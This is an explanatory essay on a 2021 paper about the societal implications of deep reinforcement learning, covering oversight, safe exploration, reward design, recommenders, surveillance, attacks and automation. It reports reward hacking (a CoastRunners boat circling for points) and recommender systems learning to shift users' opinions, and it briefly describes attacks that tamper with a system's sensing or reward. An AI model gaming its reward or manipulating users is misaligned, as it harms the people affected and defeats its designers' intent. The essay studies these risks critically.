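# Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby on the societal implications of deep reinforcement learning

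## What is deep reinforcement learning, and why study its effects before it is widely used?

Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring high reward. In 2020 its best-known results were in board games and video games, and few organisations used it for anything else. In *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021) asked how wide use of the method would affect society, and which technical advances would bring it closer. They expected problems in six areas, including human oversight of fast automated decisions and the automation of manual work. They argued that people who work on AI governance should start on these problems immediately, while DRL was still hard to use.

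### How the method works

A reinforcement learning system repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The rule that produces this number, the reward function, scores how good or bad the action was in that situation, usually without specifying what the right action would have been. More familiar kinds of machine learning start from labelled examples, such as CT scans paired with a doctor's diagnoses, and the program learns to imitate the doctor. A reinforcement learning system instead tries different actions, and the training algorithm adjusts it so that actions with higher reward become more likely.

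The product of this training is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. A good policy brings in the most reward over time, which can mean accepting less now. Whittlestone and colleagues put this in words; the usual formula is a discounted sum:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the first reward, $r_2$ the second, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly rewards count for less the later they come. Suppose a program that controls a building's cooling has two possible plans. Plan A uses power early to save it later, and earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 over three steps. Plan B does not, and earns 5, 3 and 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, plan A is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 10 = 10.9 and plan B is worth 5 + 2.7 + 1.62 = 9.32, so A is the better policy. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the totals are 4.5 and 7, so B is better.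 The rewards are the same in both cases, so which policy is better depends on the $\gamma$ the designer chooses.

Early reinforcement learning programs stored the policy as a large table with an entry for every situation. That is fine for a small maze and hopeless for a street or a game screen, where there are far too many situations to list and most of them never come up in training. A neural network can replace the table, because it can produce a sensible output for a situation it has not met before. It can also find useful features in raw data such as pixels, where earlier programs needed a human expert to prepare the inputs. (In some designs the network only estimates how valuable a situation is, and a separate rule then picks the action.)

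DeepMind's DQN, which Whittlestone and colleagues credit with starting the field, reached human-level performance on some Atari 2600 games using only the screen and the score. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world Go champion Lee Sedol. In those games, it encountered board positions that had not occurred in its training and still played moves at least as good as a human expert's.

Games suit DRL unusually well. Whittlestone and colleagues gave four conditions under which the method worked best:

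- a well-defined environment, where designers can supply observations, specify the possible actions and treat time as a series of steps;
- a clear reward function, which fits the task, gives enough information to learn from and is hard to game;
- plentiful data, meaning that the system can act and get feedback quickly and easily;
- plentiful computing power, all the more so because developers have to train many models just to find good settings for the learning process.

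Deep reinforcement learning is easier to apply to an Atari game than to a hospital ward. In the game, feedback is quick, a single score measures success, and the system can experiment freely. On the ward, outcomes can take weeks, no single score captures what doctors want, and nobody may experiment freely on patients.

Some companies had nonetheless found practical uses for DRL by 2020. Facebook used it to send more relevant notifications, Google to control the cooling of its data centres, and J.P. Morgan to automate parts of electronic trading with a system called LOXM. Robotics and manufacturing also had early uses, such as warehouse picking.

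If a factory arm learns to move one type of object from one place and is then "frozen" before release, so that it learns nothing more, it will probably fail when the object or its position changes. Whittlestone and colleagues therefore assumed that most high-impact uses of DRL would need continual learning, which goes on after a system is in use, though they thought the first deployments would probably be frozen. This assumption about continual learning shaped much of what they expected.

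### The authors and their readers

*The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* appeared in March 2021 in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, in its special track on AI and Society, after being submitted in August 2020. Jess Whittlestone, who had a policy background, worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. She was later Head of AI Policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, according to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Kai Arulkumaran, a technical researcher at Imperial College London, was the first author of a 2017 survey of deep reinforcement learning. Matthew Crosby had posts at both the Leverhulme Centre and Imperial.

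Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby wrote mainly for researchers and policy practitioners concerned with the ethics and governance of AI, and secondarily for AI researchers. The paper therefore opens with a long primer on deep reinforcement learning that contains no equations.

### The case for starting early

Whittlestone and colleagues base their argument on four premises, which are scattered through the introduction, the passage on human oversight and the start of their survey of technical progress.

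*Technical barriers were delaying deployment.* This was plainly true in 2020. Few real tasks met all four conditions, and trial and error in the physical world was slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Results were also fragile, since multiplying every reward by a constant could change them significantly.

The delay before deep reinforcement learning was widely used gave people time to prepare only if the barriers to its use fell slowly, or at least visibly. Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby offered less assurance of this than their conclusion needs. They did not expect substantial progress in the near future on safe exploration (letting a system try enough actions to learn without trying harmful ones) or on aligning rewards with human values, but they thought applications could multiply very quickly if it came. The time available to prepare was therefore unknown, which is a good reason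 to start straight away and also a reason to doubt that anyone would finish in time.

Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby thought economic pressure to hand over decisions would inevitably grow as systems became more capable. Having a person approve each decision is slow, and a system that constantly makes small adjustments to a building's energy use loses much of its value if it has to wait. The researchers wanted people to think through the trade-off between efficiency and human control before the pressure built up. Most of the urgency comes from this expected pressure, because without it regulators could wait until the technology worked and then respond to known harms instead of guessed ones.

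*Governance scholars lacked the technical background to prepare without help.* Thinking about the effects of future AI takes considerable knowledge of current techniques, and accessible introductions were scarce. This was the easiest of the premises to do something about, so Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby wrote an introduction.

Even so, work done early may not fit the technology when it arrives. Time to prepare helps only if people can tell what they are preparing for, and scholars of technology had been arguing for forty years about whether they can.

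### Collingridge's dilemma and anticipatory governance

David Collingridge posed the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them while they can still change the technology, and Collingridge thought this rarely happens. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee problems such as air pollution or leaded petrol. By the time the damage was obvious, so many other technologies depended on the car that changing one meant changing the rest.

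The argument about DRL is much like Collingridge's. DRL in 2020 was immature, as the car was in 1908, and economic pressure could make it hard to change later, as entrenchment did with the car. But Collingridge gave up on early prediction and advised people to make decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and corrected easily. Whittlestone and colleagues put most of their effort into foresight, which means following the research and working out what each advance would make possible.

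Croy's criticism of Collingridge supports studying DRL's effects early. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without estimating how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, so some prediction is unavoidable. Croy also thought prediction was often feasible, because few technologies are entirely new. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. DRL in 2020 looks more like the electric car, because recommender systems, automated trading and industrial control already existed and had known problems. The open question was how a more autonomous method would affect them.

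Anticipatory governance, a later school of thought, tries to manage technologies despite the dilemma. In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), Guston defined it as a broad capacity, extended through society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". He developed the idea in connection with the United States' nanotechnology programme. It calls for foresight, public engagement, and integration, in which social scientists work alongside natural scientists. In his slides *Anticipatory Governance as Strategic Vision* (2012), Guston traced "anticipate" to the Latin for taking something into possession beforehand, and denied that it is a synonym for "predict". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), report that the wider literature on responsible innovation also uses "anticipate" to mean exploring possibilities rather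 than predicting.

The DRL paper fits into this tradition, although it cites neither Collingridge nor Guston. Whittlestone knew the tradition's vocabulary, since the show notes for a podcast episode, TalkRL's *Jess Whittlestone on societal implications of deep reinforcement Learning, AI policy*, list a paper she wrote with Carla Zoe Cremer that has "Anticipatory and Democratic Governance of AI" in its title. But the tradition's central idea, acting while research choices remain open so that scientists can still build something different, is only implicit in the DRL paper. Whittlestone and colleagues come close to it when they ask how norms of responsibility might enter DRL research, but the reason they give for starting early is readiness. They offer plenty of foresight and call for mixed teams of DRL and governance experts, but they say almost nothing about engaging the public.

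The method Whittlestone and colleagues used has since become a recognised part of anticipatory governance. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, list five components of anticipatory governance, including "prescience", an alertness to weak signals. Prescience can include extrapolating from active research to its likely uses in industry, which fairly describes what Whittlestone and colleagues had done with DRL.

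### Three objections

Technologies are hard to predict, and Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby accepted that they could not be certain about the future of DRL. They asked only what might happen if research trends that were already successful continued and led to widespread use. Many of their claims are also conditional on a particular advance, and these can be sound even if the advance never comes. For example, if developers learn to train systems in simulation and then use them in the physical world, the public may see fewer warning signs before a release.

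Research trends are some guide to what a method will be able to do, but a much poorer guide to how people will use it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, from the UCLA Law Review, restates Collingridge's explanation that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life.

Extrapolation can also mislead people into treating a merely possible technology as certain to arrive. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, a critique of the ethics of nanotechnology, described how writers often suppose such a technology in the first half of a sentence and by the second half treat its consequences as demanding attention now. One of his examples was the argument that because machines might one day act more and more on their own, legislators should already be rewriting criminal law to make machines answerable for what they do. Another came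 from the minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. Patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later, so at a similar rate of progress they might communicate at the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from spelling out letters by concentration to transmitting thoughts. He also held that ethical concern is scarce, and that people who devote it to incredible futures neglect the technologies in front of them.

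Whittlestone and colleagues' framing question is uncomfortably close to "if present trends continue", a phrase Nordmann singled out for suspicion. But he also gave a test for such forecasts. He thought global warming deserved attention because people had first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, and because the forecast assumed no new capabilities or scientific breakthroughs. Notifications, data-centre cooling and electronic trading pass this test easily, since companies were already using DRL for them. Control of a city's energy and traffic does not, because using DRL safely there depended on advances that Whittlestone and colleagues did not expect soon. For such cases, they advised watching whether the barriers were falling. This approach keeps the forecast conditional and directs attention to present research, as Nordmann wanted.

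The remaining objection is that anticipation makes a technology seem inevitable. In a later manuscript, *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann argued that people who treat research programmes as half-formed futures consider fewer alternatives. People can prepare without doing this. Firefighters, for example, train for a plane crashing into a nuclear power plant by thinking about the world as it already is. The broader error is technological determinism, the belief that technology develops on a fixed course and society follows. This belief excuses developers from responsibility and makes regulation look pointless.

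Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, answered the same charge against their own work by arguing that a person can campaign to ban a use of AI while studying how to limit the harm in case the campaign fails. This reply partly defends Whittlestone and colleagues. They called the economic pressure inevitable, not the deployment, and they raised the possibility of keeping DRL out of some settings until someone finds a way to oversee it properly. But they did not ask whether researchers should pursue DRL at all, or work on a different method instead. Genus and Stirling warn more generally that people working on responsible innovation can give more thought to how to follow an established path than to which path to choose.

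## What problems did the paper expect?

Whittlestone and colleagues expected DRL to cause problems in six areas: human oversight, safety, the design of reward functions, data collection, security and manual work. Most of these problems already existed with other software, but DRL could make them worse. The new problems came mainly from the fact that a DRL system learns by acting and may keep learning after its release.

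### Human oversight

An expert group advising the European Commission wrote in 2019 that AI systems must allow for human oversight. This was fairly easy while most AI systems supported single decisions by a doctor, stockbroker or lawyer, who could look at each suggestion and reject it. Whittlestone and colleagues thought DRL might instead run whole processes made up of many small decisions in quick succession, such as monitoring and adjusting a building's energy use.

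Suppose the controller adjusts 200 valves once a minute, which comes to 288,000 decisions a day. Checking each decision for five seconds would take 400 hours, so the building would need 50 people working eight-hour shifts. They would still miss a lot, because whether a valve should open slightly at 10:42 depends on the other 199 valves and on what the controller will do over the next hour, and nobody can work that out in five seconds.

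Since nobody can approve every decision, people could review decisions afterwards, watch the system live and step in when necessary, or build limits into it beforehand. Each method leaves gaps. An engineer can review 300 randomly chosen decisions a day in 25 minutes, but if one decision in 10,000 is bad, the controller makes about 29 bad decisions a day and the engineer finds about one a month. Live monitoring works only if people can recognise a mistake as it happens, and there may be too much data for that, or the data may be too hard to interpret. A built-in limit could switch the controller off and alert someone whenever a room gets colder than 16 °C or warmer than 26 °C. That would catch a breakdown but miss a controller that kept the north side of the building at 17 °C all winter. Whittlestone and colleagues left open whether such limits are sufficient oversight.

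Continual learning makes all this harder, because a controller that an engineer tests and approves in March may have a different policy by June. According to Whittlestone and colleagues, no existing governance proposal dealt with this. Having several learning systems in one place also complicates matters. If two neighbouring buildings share a heat supply and each has its own controller, each controller keeps changing the conditions the other is adapting to, and an engineer who inspects only one may not find the cause of a fault. The controllers' reward functions may also conflict, in which case there is generally no single best solution, even in theory.

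People already struggled to supervise fast automation, such as electronic trading. A newer problem was that a system could keep learning after it was approved, which would make the approval out of date.

### Learning from mistakes

A DRL system learns to avoid a mistake by making it. This is harmless in a video game, but nobody can let a self-driving car hit pedestrians until it learns not to, or let an energy controller find out by experiment that it should not cut the power to a hospital. Hence the need for safe exploration, which is hard for a somewhat circular reason. To rule out harmful actions in advance, designers have to know which actions are harmful, and they often turn to DRL because they do not understand the task well enough to write the rules themselves. (The mistake can happen in a simulation instead, but then safety depends on how closely the simulation matches the real world.)

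The three researchers were most worried about power grids, traffic signals and agriculture. These systems are so complex that no person or group fully understands them, which makes DRL appealing there but also risky, because failures could kill people. Freezing the DRL system before release would prevent it from learning anything dangerous later, but engineers lacked adequate methods for checking whether the frozen policy was safe. Other kinds of machine learning have the same weakness. The need to explore is much more specific to reinforcement learning, and a system that explores by trying actions on people is in effect experimenting on them. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* that nobody holds technology companies to the usual ethical standards for such experiments.

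Whittlestone and colleagues cited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted thousands of offensive tweets in 2016 before the company took it down, to show that exploration can also do harm outside the physical world. The example is weak, because they admitted in a footnote that they did not know what type of algorithm Tay used, though they still called it a prime example of an agent that learns from feedback. Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed an attack by users but, PCWorld reported, did not explain how it worked. Many people suspected that users had asked Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay then added the phrases to its vocabulary. If so, the incident had little to do with exploration, in which a system tries out actions to see which ones bring reward, and fits better under attacks and misuse. Lee did describe a similar dilemma for Microsoft. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter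 Rants* quotes him as saying that the company "cannot fully predict all possible human interactive misuses without learning from mistakes".

### Rewards that miss their purpose, and rewards that harm others

Even a system that explores safely can learn harmful behaviour, because it learns whatever its reward function favours. Whittlestone and colleagues wrote that the reward function may fail to capture what its designers wanted, or may capture it but lead the system to harm other people.

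Their example of a reward that didn't serve its purpose comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and rewarded it for points, assuming that a high score meant winning the race. As the Manhattan Institute retells it, the boat found a sheltered lagoon with three targets and circled there, hitting them over and over. It crashed into other boats, repeatedly caught fire and never finished, yet it scored more than it could have by completing the course.

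DeepMind (2020) traced the circling to reward shaping, which means giving a system small rewards along the way because a single reward at the end is hard to learn from. Such extra rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". In the standard definition, the designer gives every situation a fixed value $\Phi$ and rewards only the change in it:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

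Here $s$ is the old situation, $s'$ the new one and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Suppose $\Phi$ measures how far along the course the boat is, and $\gamma$ is 1. A boat that circles then loses the same amount on the way back as it gained on the way out, so it gains no reward overall. The targets in CoastRunners, by contrast, gave a reward again on every lap.

The boat harmed nobody, and Whittlestone and colleagues called the example more amusing than concerning. They also described a system that is rewarded for predicting bankruptcies accurately. If it predicts that a company will fail, investors may leave and the company may fail as a result, and the system would then be rewarded for an accurate prediction.

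The building's heating can illustrate both kinds of harm. Suppose that heating a room for an hour costs 10 and causes no discomfort, while leaving the heating off costs 0 and causes 8 units of discomfort. The designer chooses a weight $w$ for discomfort and sets

$$\text{reward} = -(\text{cost} + w \times \text{discomfort})$$

Heating then earns −10 and not heating earns −8$w$, so the controller switches the heating off whenever $w$ is below 1.25. With $w = 1$, which looks like a neutral choice, the tenants freeze. A designer who wanted them to be warm has made a mistake and can correct it. But a landlord who pays the bill and does not live there may be quite happy with $w = 1$, and in that case the controller is doing what its owner wants. The controller behaves identically in both cases, so testing it will not reveal which kind of problem it has. Someone has to ask who chose the weight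 and who has to live with it. (The tenants will not agree on it either. For a frail tenant who suffers 20 units of discomfort, any weight above 0.5 would be enough to keep the heating on.)

Whittlestone and colleagues expected reward functions to favour the people who design or profit from them, even when those people mean well. Researchers had studied badly designed rewards for decades, and businesses have profited at others' expense for much longer. Deep reinforcement learning makes both problems more serious because a more capable system is better at finding whatever the reward function leaves out.

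### Do recommenders change what people want?

Social media was the paper's example of rewards that harm others. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, argued in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that algorithms designed to maximise clicks had changed users' preferences to make them more predictable, and had gradually moved people towards more extreme content. He linked the effect to a resurgence of fascism and the weakening of the European Union and NATO. Whittlestone and colleagues reported these claims without presenting evidence for or against them.

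The incentive Russell described is real, at least for a system that plans ahead. Suppose a user clicks on 50% of the items in a varied feed every month. The same user clicks on 40% of provocative items in the first month, but develops a taste for them and clicks on 60% in the second and 70% in the third. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the varied feed is worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 = 1.355 and the provocative one 0.4 + 0.54 + 0.567 = 1.507. A system that maximises reward over three months will therefore show the provocative feed and change the user's taste, while one that optimises only for the next click will show the varied feed.

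Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, called this behaviour "user tampering". They explained that a recommendation can alter a user's opinions, which the system never observes directly, and that those opinions affect later clicks. They then simulated a political content recommender using Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. It consistently learned to polarise the simulated users early on, because later recommendations that matched the new opinions succeeded more reliably. But the researchers had designed the simulated users so that recommendations could shift their opinions. The simulation shows that a system can learn to exploit such users, but it does not show how easily real people's opinions change.

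The recommenders Russell had in mind also probably did not plan ahead. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that major platforms such as Facebook had begun to integrate reinforcement learning. But Gilbert and colleagues wrote in 2022 that social media sites still relied largely on static machine learning trained on users' histories, although Google was working on reinforcement learning versions. If Gilbert and colleagues are right, the main example of harm from a DRL reward function mostly did not involve DRL. A company could still get a similar result by hand if its engineers kept whichever changes raised engagement, a kind of process Gilbert and colleagues called "human-driven RL".

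Observing a platform from outside is not enough to determine whether it changes its users. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) explains that a recommender's predictions may improve because it has learned what people like, because people have changed on their own, or because it has changed them. Researchers therefore began to alter people's feeds at random and compare the results.

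Engagement-based ranking does favour hostile material. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed and found that the ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week. People who saw fewer hostile and antidemocratic posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. They also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones, which counts against Russell's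 mechanism.

These effects are small, and a longer experiment did not find larger ones. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people across Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. On average, the new rankings reduced affective polarisation (hostility between supporters of opposing parties) by about 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Whittlestone and colleagues had feared that a reward function might not be able to serve both a company's finances and its users' welfare, but on X, at least, people did not spend less time on a less divisive feed.

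Researchers designed the rankings in those two experiments, but Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested a platform's own ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. For people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one shifted opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect, probably because it had led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts they continued to see afterwards. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

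This result changes how to read some earlier studies. During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones and found no effect on political attitudes. That finding is less reassuring than it looked, because if an algorithm changes attitudes early and the changes last, switching it off later will show no effect.

Evidence on video recommendations is mixed too. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. Some participants got recommendations that mostly agreed with the video they had just watched, and others got an even mix. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. The experiments cannot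 rule out effects on a few susceptible people, or slow effects, since a session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes. By contrast, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together increased audience polarisation and the consumption of ideologically extreme material.

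Russell was probably right that feeds can change people, but the experiments support little more than that. Gauthier and colleagues found a lasting shift in opinion, but only in one political direction and with no change in affective polarisation. None of the experiments tested whether users became more predictable, which was the core of Russell's explanation, and their results do not come close to explaining NATO's troubles.

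### Data collection

DRL usually needs a lot of data, and a system that continues to learn needs a constant supply. Whittlestone and colleagues expected this to give companies and governments a stronger reason to watch people. A city that wanted DRL to manage its energy or traffic would install sensors throughout its streets, and an online service would build increasingly detailed models of its users. Even the heating controller would work better if it had data on who was in each room and whether they felt cold.

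Surveillance and the tendency to find new uses for data were old problems. The three researchers worried that a city might collect information to save electricity and later use it for policing or tracking immigrants, and that this would mainly burden groups that already suffered discrimination. The incentive to collect personal data depends on the application. As Gilbert and colleagues noted, developers of robots can generate their data locally or in simulation, whereas systems that deal with people need data about people. The incentive could also weaken if researchers found ways to train systems on less data, though a system that keeps adapting would still need to observe its surroundings.

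### Attacks and misuse

An attacker can interfere with what a DRL system senses or with the reward it receives. A robot that is safe under normal conditions might then collide with something. Other machine learning systems can be attacked too, but attacks on DRL may be harder to notice because the system already does odd things as it explores, its training data changes constantly, and a drop in performance takes longer to show when rewards are delayed.

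People could also use a working system to do harm. Whittlestone and colleagues gave disinformation and cyberattacks as examples. A system could learn which messages persuade which people, or what gets past security tools. Propagandists and hackers already worked by trial and error, and DRL would automate that process. Defenders could use the same methods, and the researchers did not claim to know which side would gain more. They did expect misuse to become easier as DRL came to need less data and computing power, because small groups could then use it, even though the same progress would ease the surveillance problem.

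### Manual work

Economists had generally thought that many low-paid manual jobs were safe from automation for the time being, because people are far more dexterous, mobile and flexible than machines. Whittlestone and colleagues thought DRL could quickly narrow that gap, since a robot that learns from its own camera images and attempts does not need an engineer to program every movement. They knew of no forecast that explicitly took this into account. Kai-Fu Lee, for example, had named assembly-line inspectors, fruit harvesters and dishwashers as the manual workers most at risk, because they work in structured surroundings and need little dexterity or social contact. More manual jobs would be at risk if DRL made robots more dexterous and adaptable.

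Automation is the oldest of the six problems and the one the paper covers in the least depth. The paper gives no estimate of how many jobs DRL might affect or when. The researchers thought robots might take over only the dull or dangerous parts of a job, which would help workers who kept their jobs and hurt those the employer no longer needed. They left it to others to work out which outcome was more likely in which industries.

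## What did the paper recommend, and who acted on it?

The urgency of each of the six problems depends partly on which technical obstacles researchers remove first, so Whittlestone and colleagues considered what would happen if each obstacle that kept DRL out of everyday use were removed. They recommended that people who work on AI ethics and governance follow research on these obstacles, work out what it means for existing rules, and develop standards of responsible practice. Similar ideas soon appeared in other work, although only some of it cites the DRL paper.

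### How an advance can ease one problem and worsen another

The obstacles fell into three areas: learning in the real world, safe and reliable rewards, and generalisation and robustness.

Learning in the real world is slow and expensive. A robot that falls over may break, and it may take weeks to learn whether a user liked a recommended item. Training a system in simulation before using it in the physical world, known as sim-to-real transfer, avoids much of this, as does learning from less data. In model-based reinforcement learning, for example, the system learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan instead of trying everything. A system that needs fewer attempts makes fewer dangerous mistakes and gives its owner less reason for surveillance, but it is also easier to misuse.

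Researchers were looking for ways to specify what people want in a reward function. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers the reward function from demonstrations, because people often find it easier to show what they want than to write it as a formula. Multi-objective methods can produce several policies that balance goals such as cost and comfort differently, so people can choose between them after training. Other researchers worked on credit assignment, the problem of identifying which of thousands of earlier actions led to a later reward.

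Better methods for specifying rewards would make reward misspecification less common. They would also remove one of the main reasons for not using DRL, so its other problems would spread as more people used it. Developers might not use the better methods, so Whittlestone and colleagues thought standards for reward design could become more important as the methods improved. Better methods also do little about rewards that harm other people. For example, if a landlord wants to save money, a heating controller that correctly infers this will still leave the tenants cold.

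Generalisation is the ability to cope with new situations. Researchers hoped to improve it with transfer learning, which reuses what a system learned on one task for another, and with meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn. A policy that generalises well is less likely to fail when its surroundings change. It could also be used for many everyday jobs, such as controlling a cleaning robot, and safe exploration would then matter in homes as well as in factories. Poor generalisation makes it hard for outsiders to check a developer's results, because small changes in the training environment can alter what a system learns. A tester may have to rebuild that environment exactly, which costs far more in the physical world than rerunning a simulation.

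### What better simulation would do

Suppose a company's self-driving delivery vehicle needs a million kilometres of practice and has one minor collision every 10,000 kilometres while it learns. If it learns on public streets, it will have 100 collisions. Some will hurt people, but the city will also find out what kinds of mistakes the vehicle makes long before the company sells it. If it learns in simulation, the 100 collisions won't hurt anyone, but people outside the company won't see them.

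The simulation will also differ from the street. A popular remedy is domain randomisation, in which engineers vary the lighting, background and friction so that the policy works in all the variations. This protects the vehicle only within the range they choose. A vehicle with speed $v$, on a surface with friction coefficient $\mu$, needs a distance

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

to stop, where $g$ is 9.8 m/s². Suppose the engineers vary $\mu$ between 0.4, for a wet road, and 0.9, for a dry one. At 5 metres per second (18 km/h), the vehicle never needs more than 3.2 metres, so it may learn to brake 3.5 metres from an obstacle. It will then pass every test in the simulation. On ice, where $\mu$ is about 0.1, it needs 12.8 metres and hits the obstacle at 15 km/h. If the company has sold a thousand vehicles with the same policy, they will all brake too late on the first icy morning.

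Whittlestone and colleagues worried that companies could develop and release systems with little outside scrutiny, and that those systems could fail catastrophically in conditions the simulation left out. These risks do not make real collisions preferable to simulated ones. The warning signs are still in the company's files, and a regulator could recover many of them by requiring the company to disclose its simulated failures and the conditions it trained for. For example, an inspector who saw that a system was trained for friction values from 0.4 to 0.9 would know to ask about ice. The three researchers wanted people to consider how to oversee high-risk systems as simulation improved, but they did not propose such a disclosure rule.

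### Uneven progress

Because most advances have mixed effects, Whittlestone and colleagues suggested comparing the speed of different kinds of progress. Progress is uneven when DRL becomes usable faster than researchers solve its safety, alignment and security problems. For example, if water companies started using DRL without good evidence that it could withstand attacks, that would be cause for concern even before an attack. If DRL spread through complex settings without much progress in generalisation, the systems might be more brittle than they looked.

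This is sensible to look for but hard to measure. Better simulation makes DRL both more usable and safer to train, so it counts on both sides of the comparison. A lack of published safety research is also ambiguous, because a company that trains in private may have solved a problem without telling anyone, or may not have tried. Uneven progress in published research can give people years to respond, but once water companies are using DRL, much of the chance to prepare is gone.

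### Three recommendations, mostly for researchers

Whittlestone and colleagues addressed their recommendations to the AI ethics and governance community, which they wanted to:

- track progress in DRL and its uses, possibly by extending existing projects such as the AI Index, an annual report on the state of AI;
- examine what DRL means for existing governance initiatives, including standards and regulation, which tended to treat "AI" as a single thing;
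- establish notions of responsible DRL development, preferably in teams that combine DRL experts with ethics and governance experts.

They also posed two broad research questions. The first was what oversight, risk assessment and technical assurances people should require before using DRL in high-stakes settings, and what safety engineers could teach them. The second was how designers could account for everyone a reward function affects and for the long-term consequences of pursuing it.

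The researchers gave policymakers only scattered advice. Their most specific suggestion was that regulators find ways to require transparency about where recommender systems use DRL. This built on a call by the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation for more transparency about online targeting. The researchers also wrote that privacy laws should take into account changing incentives to collect data, and that policymakers would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for an explanation people can understand.

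Anyone who tried to follow the tracking recommendation would not know what to measure, how large a change should prompt action, or who should act. For the delivery vehicle, the indicator might be how much more often it fails on the road than in simulation, the threshold might be twice as often, and the responsible body might be the authority that licenses vehicles. People could argue about all three, but without them nobody has to act when failures increase. A paper meant as a starting point can leave such details to others, but most of the work needed to make this recommendation usable was in settling them.

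### Tracking: canaries and government monitors

Whittlestone co-wrote two other papers in 2021 that supply some of what was missing. One of them, *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021), proposed a way to decide which kinds of progress are worth watching. It appeared a few weeks before the DRL paper and does not cite it, so it cannot count as a response.

The method starts with an event that people want warning of, such as AI becoming good enough to manipulate elections. Experts list the milestones that would probably come before it. They then draw a graph with an arrow from milestone A to milestone B if progress on A would allow progress on B. A milestone that has many arrows leading out of it, or that is a bottleneck on the way to something important, is called a "canary", after the birds that warned miners of bad air.

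Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated the method with AI that performs as well as an average adult on economically relevant tasks. They drew the graph themselves, using the limitations of current AI that 25 experts had named in earlier interviews. One of their three canaries was flexible memory, the ability to store, retrieve and update knowledge. Arrows led from it to continual learning and to coping with long delays between actions and rewards. Both were weak points of DRL, so someone using this graph to track DRL would have followed research on memory as well as scores in games.

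This is more selective than extending the AI Index. Cremer and Whittlestone criticised the AI Index and similar projects for tracking many indicators without a systematic way to tell which mattered most. They also wanted warnings to start public discussions, an idea that hardly appears in the DRL paper.

But their graph was only an illustration, because two people had drawn it and the method depends on a varied group of experts arguing about the arrows. They acknowledged that a canary may give little warning if the next advances follow quickly, and that a good map of the route to a dangerous capability could help people develop it sooner. They still thought a false alarm was usually better than a missed warning, so they favoured a low threshold for calling something a canary.

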